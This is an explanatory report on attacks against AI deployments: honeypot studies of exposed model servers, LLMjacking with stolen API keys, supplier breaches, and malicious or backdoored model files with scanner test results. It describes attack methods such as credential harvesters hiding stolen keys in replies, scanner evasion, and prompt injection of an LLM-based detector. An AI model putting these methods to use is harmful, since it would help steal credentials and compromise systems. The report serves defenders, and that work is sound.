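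SentinelLABS also reports that 48% of the servers advertised "tool-calling", which it describes as the ability to run code and use outside systems. That description goes too far, because in Ollama the label means only that the model can write a request for an action. Another program has to carry out the action, and a server with the label may not have one.

### What strangers do when they find one

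In 2026, two research teams put decoys, known as honeypots, on the internet to see who would connect to them. Honeypots have no legitimate users, so everything that reaches them comes from someone searching, testing or attacking.

Elzer and colleagues built Ollure, which imitates an Ollama server but has no model behind it. They ran four copies for 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September, two in a commercial data centre in Frankfurt and two on a university network. In each place, one copy gave fixed replies, while the other remembered a visitor's earlier requests and could do simple arithmetic. The arithmetic mattered because nearly 60% of the requests to Ollure's main text command were questions such as 7 times 8, a quick way to check that a working model is responding.

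The four decoys logged 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses. Just over 79% of the interactions were requests for the software version or for information about the models. Visitors requested toxic material, such as drug recipes, only 19 times, even though they had tried hundreds of times to download models with their safety training removed.

Management commands made up 1.4% of the traffic. Most were attempts to download models, often under invented names, apparently to test whether the command worked. The rest included clear attacks, such as 55 requests that gave the location of a sensitive file (for example, one holding cloud credentials) instead of a model name. Others were attempts to install cryptomining software. In 27 requests, someone tried to plant a message asking the model's users for a bitcoin "donation" in the name of a small business that finds security flaws. One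 visitor using a Russian internet provider tried to exploit a long series of known flaws and labelled the attempts with CVE numbers, some of which were unrelated or did not exist.

Hammouchi and Lenzini's decoy, InferD, covered more kinds of software with fewer machines. A single server imitated 14 services, including Ollama, vLLM, LiteLLM and the interfaces of commercial providers, for eight weeks between May and July. It answered with prepared replies and ran nothing that visitors sent. The first requests arrived within hours. InferD recorded 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses, and 71% of those addresses sent only one request. Requests for the list of models or the server's front page made up 64% of the total.

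The most serious finding was a set of 601 requests, from just three addresses, to the imitation LiteLLM gateway. Each contained a credential harvester, a program that searches a machine for passwords and keys. It would have searched the settings of running programs for about 80 kinds of secret, including OpenAI and Anthropic keys, then read the gateway's configuration file and used the machine's own cloud identity to request more secrets from the company's stores. A second version, which also covered Microsoft's cloud, appeared three days later, so somebody was still developing the program.

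The harvester was also designed to return the stolen keys inside the gateway's ordinary reply, disguised as the description of a tool. A defender watching for unusual outgoing connections would have seen none. At the insurer, the stolen keys would have included the one for the outside provider.

Most of the traffic in both studies was therefore cataloguing, and some of it came from legitimate scanning services that index the whole internet. The remainder still matters, because any one of the 601 requests could have compromised the imitation gateway if it had been real and vulnerable. A catalogue of open servers also lets an attacker act quickly when someone publishes a new flaw.

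Neither study can show how often real servers are successfully attacked. InferD ran in one location and Ollure in two, and InferD's designers present their results as a check that the instrument works, not as an estimate for the whole internet. Counting addresses is also an unreliable way to count attackers. One address sent more than 63,000 requests to a single decoy, while an attacker using many addresses could look like many people. Skilled attackers are probably under-represented, because anyone who gives InferD a problem that needs reasoning will soon discover that there is no model and leave.

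### How the flaws work

Several of the attacks on the decoys relied on types of flaw in serving software that have long been familiar in ordinary web security. Each type has had real consequences in at least one case involving AI.

The simplest flaw is missing authentication, which lets anyone who can reach the software use its powerful functions. Ray runs whatever jobs its users submit, so a stranger who can reach an unprotected cluster can run code on it without a conventional exploit. In March 2024 Oligo, a security company, reported that attackers had been doing this for months in a campaign it named ShadowRay, stealing credentials and mining cryptocurrency on other companies' clusters. Ray's developers disputed that the missing authentication was a vulnerability, because their instructions told operators to keep clusters on a trusted network. In November 2025 Oligo described a second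 campaign, in which compromised clusters searched for other open clusters and attacked them.

The dispute matters because developers who regard a behaviour as intended may not issue a patch, so a company that installs every update can remain exposed. The developers' position has some logic, since a program built to run other people's code has to accept code. But the program can also check who is sending the code, and a warning in the documentation is a weak substitute for that check.

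Path traversal occurs when a program accepts a file name from an outside source and fails to stop it from pointing beyond the intended folder. Ollama had such a flaw in 2024, known as Probllama, which the cloud-security company Wiz discovered. An attacker could tell an open server to download a model from a registry the attacker controlled. If the registry's list of the model's files contained a disguised location, Ollama would write the attacker's file elsewhere on the disk. That file could lead the machine to run the attacker's code, giving the attacker control of the host. Hammouchi and Lenzini attribute the severity partly to Ollama's recommended set-up for several users, which let strangers reach the flaw over the network.

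In request forgery, an attacker gets a server to send a request that the attacker could not usefully send directly. This works because other machines trust the server, or because the server attaches a secret to what it sends. A LiteLLM flaw from 2024 let an attacker make the gateway forward a request, with the provider's key attached, to an address the attacker chose. The insurer's virtual keys would not protect against this. Visitors to Ollure tried to exploit other machines' trust in the server, asking it to "download a model" from the internal address where cloud companies issue temporary credentials to their customers' machines.

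Command injection makes a program run text supplied by an outsider as a command. The 601 harvester requests used a LiteLLM feature that lets an administrator test a connection between models and an outside tool before saving it. If the tool runs on the gateway's own machine, the test starts whatever program the request names. Hammouchi and Lenzini class abuse of this feature as command injection, although the fit is a little awkward because the request has a field for the command, so an attacker doesn't have to disguise it to get past a check. The feature is reasonable for a trusted administrator, but a stranger who can reach it can run programs on the gateway's machine.

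Errors in handling memory are another danger, and one became public in 2026. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) describes "Bleeding Llama", a flaw that the security company Cyera found in the way Ollama reads model files. A model file states the size and position of each of its parts. If an attacker sends a file with false figures, Ollama reads past the end of the file's data into neighbouring memory, which may hold sensitive information. The attacker does not need to log in. The 300,000 in the title is the number of servers that Cyera considered reachable from the internet, not the number attacked.

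Patches for such flaws can take a long time to arrive. The Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Ollama downloadBlob Improper Validation of Array Index Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2026) describes an error that lets a stranger disrupt an Ollama server without logging in. The initiative, which passes researchers' discoveries on to software makers, reported the flaw in May 2025. It published the flaw in July 2026 with the label "0Day", which it uses for flaws made public before a fix. During that time, updating Ollama every week would not have protected an insurer's server, but closing the server to the internet would have.

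### When one customer can reach another

The insurer could avoid running a server by renting space on a service that hosts models for many customers. It would then depend on the host to isolate customers from one another, and Wiz found in 2024 that two large services had failed to do so.

The first was Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models, which also runs models for its users. Wiz's researchers uploaded a model file containing hidden code, and the service ran the code when it loaded the model. The file format allows this, and Hugging Face had placed each customer's model in a separate compartment. But the researchers could obtain the credentials of the underlying machine from inside their compartment, and could have used them to reach other customers' models.

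The Wiz researchers also gained access to AI Core, a service from the German business-software company SAP. AI Core lets customers run their own training jobs, so the researchers could run code there without a malicious file. They found a setting that lifted the network restrictions on their job, which let them reach internal services that required no password. Through these services they obtained other customers' cloud credentials and eventually administrator rights over the cluster. Like many owners of Ray and Ollama servers, SAP's engineers had assumed that anyone who could reach the internal network was allowed to be there. Both companies fixed the problems after Wiz reported them.

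These cases fit the American idea of gates better than an open server does. The researchers had ordinary accounts that entitled them to one area of the system, and the weakness was in the barriers around the other areas. A criminal who took the same route could hardly claim to have mistaken another company's credentials for a public service. Such a break-in would be harder for the insurer to prevent than a stranger's visit to its own server, because it can check whether that server is open to the internet but can't inspect the barriers inside someone else's system.

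## Stolen keys and misused accounts

An intruder with a working key does not need an open server or a software flaw. Suppose a developer at the insurer writes the outside provider's key into a program and publishes it on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. A stranger copies the key and sends the provider a request. The provider's server confirms that the key is valid and answers. The software has worked as intended, because an API key proves only that the sender has the key.

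People who sign in with a password often have to give a second proof of identity, such as a code on their phone. A program running unattended can't do that, so its key is usually enough to gain access. Thieves can also get round the second proof. After a successful login, a website gives the user's browser a temporary credential, called a token, so that the user doesn't have to sign in again on every page. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) describes a fake application portal run by a group that Google calls UNC6993. The portal sent visitors to a real AI service and tricked them into pasting back data containing their token. Although the login system worked correctly, the token let the group into their accounts without a password or a second proof.

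### How a leaked key becomes someone else's bill

Researchers at Sysdig, a cloud-security company, first reported LLMjacking in May 2024. Sysdig defines it as the unauthorised use of cloud-hosted language models through compromised credentials, programming interfaces or exposed servers. The most detailed recent account is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which draws on break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business.

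Thieves first get keys from public code, badly configured systems and the code a website sends to its visitors' browsers, or by tricking people into handing them over. Malware can also harvest keys from a developer's machine. According to The Hacker News, the most common way in was a stolen or exposed cloud identity token, which is more dangerous than a key for one model because it opens part of a company's cloud account. A thief with enough rights there can switch on AI services, so even a company that uses no AI can receive a large bill for them. Sugue (2026) notes in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that in several of Google's cases the victim had never activated those services.

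The thief then checks that the key works. A harmless question is enough, such as the sums that strangers sent to the decoy servers, and costs a fraction of a cent. Wiz's *llmjacking via laravel exploitation* describes a script that instead tested stolen credentials and listed what each one permitted without running any real queries, most likely to avoid detection.

A thief can use a working key or sell it. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports that Google has begun to see a division of labour between criminals who obtain access and criminals who make money from it. The sellers pool stolen access and resell it through gateways that Google calls "LLM Mixers". These gateways serve criminals in roughly the same way that the insurer's gateway serves its staff. If a victim cancels one key, the gateway can move its customers to another.

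Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) found that some people wanted stolen access for their own free use, while others sold it to users banned by their AI provider or to buyers in countries under sanctions. These customers can't easily buy access legitimately, because the provider would refuse them.

The owner pays for all of this and may not know until the charges appear. One attacker in Google's investigations used a method the researchers called "burn and rotate". Sugue explains that the attacker created and deleted short-lived accounts while watching the cloud provider's billing page to measure the cost to the victim.

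### What the theft costs

Google reported charges of more than $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before they cut off the thieves' access. These are the worst cases among companies that needed outside help, so they are a poor guide to the typical theft, but they show how quickly the cost can grow. In one case, thieves made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours.

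Suppose that thieves sent 500,000 requests in eight hours with the insurer's key, and that the outside provider charged list prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. A short question of 300 tokens with an answer of 200 would cost about two-thirds of a cent, and 500,000 such requests would cost $3,250. A coding agent, however, may send a large part of a program with each request. At 20,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, each request would cost 12.5 cents, and all 500,000 would cost $62,500. If the thieves kept up that rate around the clock, the insurer would owe $187,500 a day. Discounts for repeated text would lower this figure, but bills of the size Google reported don't require an extraordinary number of requests if the requests are long.

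The resale price has little to do with these costs. Sugue describes one service that offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month while shifting almost $1 million in model costs to a victim. At the prices above, $60 would pay for 480 of the long requests. An honest reseller offering unlimited use would lose money on any customer who sent more than that, while the thief loses nothing. The thief also gains far less than the victim loses, since collecting $1 million at $60 a month would take more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions.

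Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptomining on stolen machines, because a cryptominer uses up a victim's computing power gradually, whereas a stolen model account can produce a large bill within hours.

### The Mythos Preview case and insiders

A person who misuses access may have had some right to it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find flaws in software, and limited it to about 40 companies so that they could strengthen their defences before a wider release. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private chat on Discord, a messaging service, had been using the model since the day it was announced. They still had access when Bloomberg published its report, and had not used the model for cyberattacks.

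One member of the group was a third-party contractor for Anthropic. According to Bloomberg, the group combined the contractor's access with a guess about the model's online location. They based the guess on information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI training work. *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking* (Schappert, 2026) adds that the group used bots to search the web.

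Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to the model "through one of our third-party vendor environments", but it did not confirm the group's account of what happened. The word "leaked" in the Fortune headline may mislead readers, because Bloomberg described people using the model, not copying its weights.

A private address keeps casual visitors away, but anyone who learns it can try to connect. Guessing the address was therefore not enough to get the group in, as they still needed access that the software would accept. If Bloomberg's account is right, their success depended on someone who was legitimately entitled to use some part of a supplier's systems.

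The contractor's position therefore differed from that of the other members. An outsider with a stolen key has no permission, and the key makes their requests look like the owner's. An insider who exceeds their permission signs in as themselves. If a claims handler at the insurer looks up a neighbour's medical report, or one of its engineers runs a private business on the company's API key, the system has identified the person correctly. The problem is either that the account can reach too much or that the person misuses its access. Whether the law treats an insider's misuse as unauthorised access is a separate question.

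The remedies also differ. After an outsider steals a key, the insurer can cancel it and give the rightful user a new one. A new key would not stop a dishonest insider, so the insurer has to restrict what the account can do or remove the person. Insiders are also harder to notice, since they may connect from the usual office, during working hours, to systems they use every day. An insider who lends a login to friends creates both problems, and an operator who only cancels that login, as if the friends had stolen it, could leave the insider free to share the next one.

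David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people across the 40 companies had probably gained access to Mythos. That is reasonable given the numbers, but he also said that if a Discord group had got in, then China had too. The case provides no direct evidence for this, since the group's route depended on one particular contractor and a capable spy agency would not need to follow it.

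### When one supplier holds many customers' keys

The insurer could guard its keys carefully and still lose them through a supplier. Braintrust sells software for testing and monitoring AI applications, and it stores customers' keys for AI providers so that the software can call the providers' models. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*, which quotes the company's notice, reports that Braintrust learned of suspicious behaviour on 4 May 2026 and found that hackers had entered one of its Amazon cloud accounts, which probably gave them access to those keys. Braintrust emailed customers the next day.

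Braintrust confirmed that the incident had affected at least one customer, and three others reported suspicious jumps in their use of AI providers. The company advised every customer to replace the keys they had stored with it. Customers with no sign of misuse could not assume their keys were safe, because a thief can copy a key without changing it or stopping it from working, and the owner may notice nothing until somebody uses the copy. Jaime Blasco of the security company Nudge Security said that each AI testing, monitoring or gateway tool a company adopts becomes a "credential warehouse".

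Fireworks AI, which runs open models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two intrusions in October 2026. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) presents the company's notices in chronological order. On 6 October, Fireworks found that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. The intruder had reached the settings of evaluation jobs, where customers had stored API keys and tokens. At the time, Fireworks said it had no evidence that the intruder had accessed customers' models, datasets or requests.

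Fireworks revised that assessment on 9 November, after an investigation with Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42. It said that the intruder had also reached account and billing information, as well as secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights for a limited set of accounts. It also disclosed the second intrusion, on 24 October. According to the notice quoted in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026), an intruder reached Fireworks' research machines through the compromised cloud provider that hosted them and ran an unauthorised program that exposed more customer data. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach involved tens of thousands of files.

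Fireworks linked its problems to LLMjacking and attributed the first intrusion to a financially motivated criminal group. It has not explained how the intruder first got the company's internal credentials. Three of its customers have described what happened to them, though David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three incidents.

Uber had built a cloud environment for its supplier Fireworks to use. Fireworks detected misuse of its credentials on 6 October. The next day, an intruder used valid Fireworks credentials to read driver's licence data in Uber's environment without triggering Uber's alerts. Uber received a warning and cut the connection on 9 October. A supplier's investigators may need time to work out whom to warn, but an intruder can still use stolen credentials to access customers' systems during that time.

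Cursor, which makes an AI-assisted program for writing software, had issued an access key to its supplier Fireworks. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the attack to that key. The key gave access to records of coding agents' work, some of which still contained credentials. Those credentials led to a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, an add-on for programmers, which Cursor's marketplace offered for about 11 hours on 29 October. Cursor's *Security notice* puts the number of affected users at no more than 5,000. Cursor does not place all the blame on Fireworks, and says that the incident involved "data we stored and shared, credentials we issued, and systems we operate".

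Notion, which makes software for shared notes and documents, had users' chats exposed in an intrusion at Fireworks, which held some of its data. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) says that Fireworks reported a small exposure of artificial test data on 2 November, then warned on 6 November that the intruders might have reached customers' data. The exposed data included transcripts of chats with Notion's AI from fewer than 1% of its workspaces. Most had no label showing who wrote them, but a chat is not anonymous if its author typed a name into it. Notion advised affected customers to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into chats. It had deleted its data from Fireworks on 4 November, which prevented further exposure but did not remove copies the intruders already had.

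Fireworks' and Notion's statements seem to conflict, but they probably refer to different data. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that Fireworks said its inference service keeps no customer data by default and that it had no evidence of leaked prompts or answers. Notion, however, had used Fireworks to classify old chats for a feature that showed customers how they used AI. Fireworks probably held those chats as a dataset for a job. If so, a promise not to keep live prompts did not protect Notion's users, because Fireworks had received the same text in the dataset.

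One of these customers had given the supplier a login to a private environment, another a key to a store, and the third a set of conversations. The insurer could ask its own suppliers which of its data and credentials they hold, and limit each key to the access the work requires. It would still rely on them to notice an intruder and report the intrusion quickly.

### Fifty thousand credentials in ten days

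The largest recent campaign did not depend on a shared supplier. *React2Keys*, a report published by the security company CloudSEK on 30 November 2026, describes an automated operation that took more than 50,000 credentials from over 19,000 victims. *AI-Powered React2Keys Campaign Stole 50,000 Credentials From 400 Organizations* (Faisal, 2026) dates the operation from 9 to 19 November and counts the 19,000 as servers. CloudSEK got into the attackers' infrastructure and recovered their records, including a log of 1.9 million lines, so its figures have a better basis than estimates from scanning the internet.

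The attackers entered through React2Shell, a known flaw in software for building websites. The flaw let them run code on servers whose owners had not installed the fix. Public logs list the security certificates issued to websites, and the attackers checked six of these logs every three minutes for new targets. A company could be attacked within minutes of launching a vulnerable site.

The campaign began with a software flaw, but its later steps needed only valid credentials. IntelFusions' *Next.js hackers steal AI and cloud keys from exposed servers* (2026) reports that the attackers' program gathered every secret it could find, estimated each one's value, and tested the most valuable first. It tried stolen AI keys with about ten providers. It also took login tokens for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and ran the model on the victims' subscriptions. When Amazon's cloud service required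 a form before an account could use Anthropic's models, a script filled it in using the victim's credentials.

The attackers used stolen cloud accounts to find more victims, and ran at least one of their scanning programs inside such an account. Fadilpašić (2026), in *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers*, writes that the victims paid for most of it. That would make the campaign partly self-financing, because each useful cloud account lowered the cost of finding the next.

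Some of the 50,000 credentials were unrelated to AI services, such as database passwords and keys for payment systems and cryptocurrency exchanges, so the total shows the scale of the theft and not the number of hijacked models. The attackers also may not have used them all. *React2Keys Campaign Steals 50,000 Credentials via React2Shell Exploitation* (Arghire, 2026) describes them as stockpiling high-value credentials, so a victim with a normal bill in November could still receive an unusually high one later.

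Fixing the flaw does not cancel the copied keys, and the attackers also added their own login to compromised servers. An owner who only installed the update would have left them two other ways in.

### Why content filters miss a key thief

A jailbreaker and a key thief can send requests to the same model through the same provider. The jailbreaker is allowed to use the model but tries to get answers it is meant to refuse, whereas the thief's use is unauthorised even if the requests are harmless.

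| | Ordinary request | Forbidden request |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted user | Normal use | Attempted jailbreak |
| User with a stolen key | Theft that a content filter has no reason to stop | Theft and attempted jailbreak together |

A content filter checks prompts and answers for forbidden material, such as instructions for making a weapon. It cannot distinguish thieves from customers if both ask for translations and computer code. A stricter filter would block more customers without catching more thieves. For the same reason, the filter does not detect people who use valid accounts to ask a model large numbers of ordinary questions in order to imitate it.

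The useful evidence of a stolen key is in how the account is used. An insurer that usually sends a few thousand requests a day should notice the same day if that number jumps to 500,000, or if requests go to a model it has never used. But a thief who adds only a few hundred requests a day, from a computer in the insurer's country, might go unnoticed for months. A spending cap limits the loss in both cases because it doesn't depend on telling the thief from the customer. If the thief reaches the cap, though, the insurer's claims handlers may also lose access.

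The Hacker News reports that some people get free computing by persuading a company's customer-support chatbot to write code for them. They have the same goal as a key thief, but they attack through the model. Stricter instructions or a filter on the chatbot's answers might stop them, but would not stop someone using a stolen key.

Buyers of stolen access may also make forbidden requests, and a filter can refuse these as it would refuse anyone's. But the provider will find it harder to act against the buyer. Providers normally ban a jailbreaker by closing the account, and here the account belongs to the insurer. Closing it would cut off the victim, while the buyer could move to another stolen key. Some buyers turned to stolen access because they had already been banned, which shows that a ban achieves little when stolen keys are cheap.

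Intruders can also avoid the provider's scrutiny by running AI models on systems they have broken into. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google suspects UNC6508, an espionage group linked to China, of doing this in victims' cloud environments, where it uses the victims' computing power and attracts less outside monitoring. Intruders who bring their own model can choose one without a content filter.

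## Malware carried in model files and datasets

The insurer built its claims model from one it had downloaded. An intruder could have got in through that download without a stolen key or an open server, because the insurer's staff would have opened the file on its systems themselves. An AI deployment is infected when malware is running on one of its machines or is in place to run there later. Malware that starts inside the inference server normally gets the server's permissions, so it can reach whatever an intruder could reach by exploiting a flaw in the server.

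### Four things people call an infected model

Some model files run code when a program loads them. If someone wrote that code to harm the machine's owner, it is malware, and loading the file infects the machine. But legitimate libraries use the same mechanism to rebuild their models, so a file that runs code is not necessarily malware.

An attacker can also hide a program in a model's weights. Each weight has more digits than the model needs, so the attacker can replace the last few with pieces of the program and barely change the model's answers. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs to Create Malicious AI* (Nabeel and Starov, 2025) mentions two research projects, EvilModel and MaleficNet, that hid malware in weights with little effect on performance. The insurer's model has 70 billion weights, so one bit from each could hold almost nine gigabytes.

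The inference server only does arithmetic with the hidden malware. The machine is not infected until another program extracts the malware and runs it. An attacker who can run that other program already has access to the machine, so hiding malware in this way only helps them smuggle in more of it.

A model can do harm using only the operations that its framework provides. TensorFlow, for example, saves a model as a graph of connected operations. Most of these are arithmetic, but some can read files or use the network. Someone could combine them so that the model sends a private file to a stranger whenever it makes a prediction. Such a model is malware because it acts against its owner, just as a harmful script is malware even if it uses only an operating system's standard commands.

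Smith and Ingram reproduce an example of a model with a backdoor in its weights that makes it read a stop sign as a speed limit sign if the stop sign has a yellow square on it. The computer performs the same operations as it would for a model without the backdoor, and the harm comes from the wrong answer. Such a model runs no foreign code, so it is not malware.

A backdoored model cannot open a file or connect to another machine unless another program acts on its answers, although its weights are arguably a kind of instruction too, chosen by the attacker to hurt the owner. The usual response to malware is to find the foreign program and remove it, but here there would be nothing to remove except the model.

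Some backdoors are harder to classify because the attacker adds operations to the model's computational graph instead of changing its weights. These operations check for a trigger and, when they find it, return an answer the attacker chose in advance. Security companies call this an architectural backdoor. It meets the definition of malware because someone has written extra instructions into the model, even if those instructions only produce a wrong answer.

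### How loading a pickle file runs code

Pickle is Python's built-in method of saving objects, and many model files use it. A saved model may contain parts that Python can rebuild only by calling a function, such as one that turns a block of data into a grid of weights. A pickle file therefore contains a short program for rebuilding the object. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, describe how a small interpreter inside Python carries out that program when someone loads the file:

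1. An instruction names a function, and the interpreter imports it from the Python library that contains it.
2. Other instructions supply the values that the function will work on.
3. A further instruction makes the interpreter call the function with those values.
4. The interpreter keeps the result as a part of the model and continues until it reaches the end, when it returns the finished object.

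The interpreter will import almost any function, including those that pass commands to the operating system. If a malicious file names one of these functions, the command runs at the third step. The rest of the file can still produce a working model, so the person who loaded it may notice nothing wrong. Security researchers have warned of this danger since 2011.

SafeTensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, avoids the problem by storing only the weights and the labels needed to arrange them. The loading software already contains the code that builds the model, and it copies the weights into place. Because the format has no instruction for calling a function, an attacker who edits the file can change the weights or stop the file from loading, but cannot add a command for the software to run.

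The protection gained by storing only numbers assumes that the loading software has no serious bugs, such as the Bleeding Llama flaw in Ollama.

### Keras Lambda layers and the downgrade problem

Keras is a library for building models that comes with TensorFlow. It lets developers add a Lambda layer, a step that runs a function they supply whenever someone runs the model. The model file contains the function itself, whereas a pickle file calls functions by name. JFrog (2025), which sells software-security tools, explains that Keras stores the function as compiled Python code in Base64 text, which makes it hard for a scanner to read.

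Smith and Ingram report that Keras added a "safe mode" after version 2.12 to prevent this. But newer versions still have to open models saved in older ones, and they use the old, vulnerable code to do it. In a downgrade attack, an attacker supplies a malicious model in the old format, which may run even on a machine with fully updated software. Keras's developers could prevent this attack by removing the old code, but harmless models in the old format would then stop loading.

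Newer protections have also had flaws. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) describes one, CVE-2025-1550, that let custom layers run code despite Keras's security features. JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) reassessed 28 flaws that the US national vulnerability database had rated critical, and kept that rating only for CVE-2025-1550.

### Turning TensorFlow's own functions against its users

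TensorFlow's current default format, SavedModel, uses neither pickle nor Lambda layers. Nabeel and Starov, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated whether it could still carry malware. They presented their study in September 2025 and republished it in January 2026.

The researchers began with four abilities that malware needs: reading files, writing files, sending data and receiving data. TensorFlow has obvious functions for all four, but scanners can easily flag them. They therefore looked for functions with another official purpose, such as printing or debugging, that could do the same things. A function was useful only if TensorFlow would save it as part of the model.

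TensorFlow has thousands of functions, so the researchers built an AI agent to search its source code. A language model planned each step and chose among four tools for identifying functions that TensorFlow saves, assessing what each could do, looking up the documentation and searching the web. The language model sometimes wrote examples that did not work, so people checked the results. The study lists seven example functions, which together cover all four abilities. One of them, intended for debugging, can send data to another machine.

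The researchers then built two demonstrations around a toy model that fits a straight line to data. One read a private file and sent its contents to the attacker when the victim asked for a prediction. The other downloaded a malicious program and wrote it to the victim's disk. The researchers had no function that would start the program directly, so they arranged for it to start later. Nabeel and Starov say that some of these abuses cannot be detected by the scanners on model hubs, the public libraries where people share models. The study shows that the method is possible but gives no evidence that criminals use it.

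One proposed detector checks models that have already passed an ordinary scan. It gives the model's graph to a language model, which identifies operations that could read, write, send or receive data, looks for suspicious sequences of them, and then judges whether the graph as a whole is malicious. The sequence matters because harmless models may also read files, for example to load a vocabulary, but they have much less reason to then send the contents elsewhere.

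The study does not report how many malicious models this detector catches or how many harmless ones it wrongly flags, so its accuracy is unknown. The detector may also be vulnerable to prompt injection, because an attacker who writes the graph can put text in it for the language model to read. Nabeel and Starov recommend running any untrusted model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, even if no scanner has flagged the model.

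### How many malicious models there are

Researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024. The site has since grown to more than two million models. Two recent counts differ by a factor of about 100 because they measure different things.

By 1 April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories, the folders in which people publish models. It found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. Protect AI flags any ability to run arbitrary code, whatever the code appears to do, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. Its total therefore measures how many models could carry an attack.

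JFrog's 2026 report puts the number of malicious models on Hugging Face at 495. These had live payloads, meaning code that would do harm, such as stealing credentials or opening a connection through which an attacker could control the machine. Hugging Face gained 1.4 million models in 2025. If all 495 were among them, about one in 2,800 new models was malicious.

Two academic scans found rates above and below that. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) cites one that found 91 malicious models among 760,000, or about one in 8,400, and another that found 14 among 12,793, or about one in 900. The scans used different samples and detectors, so the difference between their rates does not show a change over time. JFrog's figure does not show a trend either, because its report had not tracked Hugging Face before. However, Kellas and colleagues cite a study that found that the rate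 of malicious uploads rose fivefold from one year to the next.

All these counts leave out malicious files that the scanners missed. They also include some files that harmed nobody, since researchers upload malicious models to test the scanners. None of them measures how many people loaded a malicious model, which would be a better indication of the damage.

### How scanners work and what they miss

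Most scanners read a pickle file's instructions without running them and list the functions that the file would call. They compare this list with a denylist of dangerous functions, an allowlist of safe ones, or both. Hugging Face's Picklescan relies on a denylist, according to a researcher at the security company ReversingLabs quoted in CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*. ModelTracer instead loads the model and monitors its requests to the operating system.

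When a model file is loaded, a restricted loader blocks any function that is not on its allowlist. PyTorch, the most popular framework for building models, now uses one by default. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, which analyses each machine-learning library's source code to work out which functions that library's models need, then allows only those.

Kellas and colleagues tested four tools on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. Pradhan and colleagues inserted malicious code into popular models using three new methods, then tested five tools on 3,000 malicious and 3,000 harmless models.

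| Tool | Malicious models missed, Kellas and colleagues | Harmless models flagged or blocked, Kellas and colleagues | Malicious models missed, Pradhan and colleagues | Harmless models flagged or blocked, Pradhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | not tested | not tested | 100% | 0% |
| ModelScan | 10.7% | 6.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Fickling | not tested | not tested | 0% | 94.5% |
| ModelTracer | 47.6% | 0% | 10.6% | 0% |
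| PyTorch's restricted loader | 0% | 37.7% | 32.0% | 1.8% |
| PickleBall | 0% | 20.2% | not tested | not tested |

The same tool can perform very well in one test and poorly in the other. ModelScan caught most of the malicious models that Kellas and colleagues had collected, but none of those that Pradhan and colleagues had designed to evade scanners. PyTorch's loader blocked many harmless models in the test by Kellas and colleagues because that test included image-recognition and other models that need functions outside the loader's allowlist. Pradhan and colleagues used popular text-generation models, which seldom need such functions. Fickling caught every malicious model in their test, but it is of little practical use because it also flagged 94.5% of the harmless ones.

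Denylists miss some attacks because Python has many ways to do the same thing. An attacker can run a forbidden function indirectly by calling a permitted one that calls it. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) also found 22 routes by which common AI libraries load pickle data, and existing scanners missed 19 of them.

Scanners also miss malware when the harmful part is not in the file being scanned. JFrog describes a model that scanners marked as safe, although loading it made the computer fetch and load a second, malicious model. ModelTracer can catch some such behaviour because it monitors models as they run, but it flags only certain actions, such as starting a program or connecting to a network. It missed models that read or wrote private files, because file access is not one of the actions it flags.

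The attack that Pradhan and colleagues found hardest to detect works only if the victim first installs a tampered software package. The package replaces a component that PyTorch's loader allows, and the loader accepts the replacement because it checks only the component's name. The loader stopped only 39 of the 1,000 models that used this method. The package could do harm without any model, so the method matters mainly because it splits the attack between the package and the model file, and a scanner that checks only the model file detects nothing unusual.

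Scanners also raise many false alarms. In March 2025, JFrog examined all the Hugging Face models that pickle scanning had marked "unsafe" and judged more than 96% of them harmless. Many of the alarms came from a Python function that retrieves part of an object by name. Attackers can misuse it, but ordinary image-recognition models use it too. Scanning had marked at least 28,000 other models "suspicious", including one with three million downloads a month. JFrog argues that people learn to ignore warnings when there are so many.

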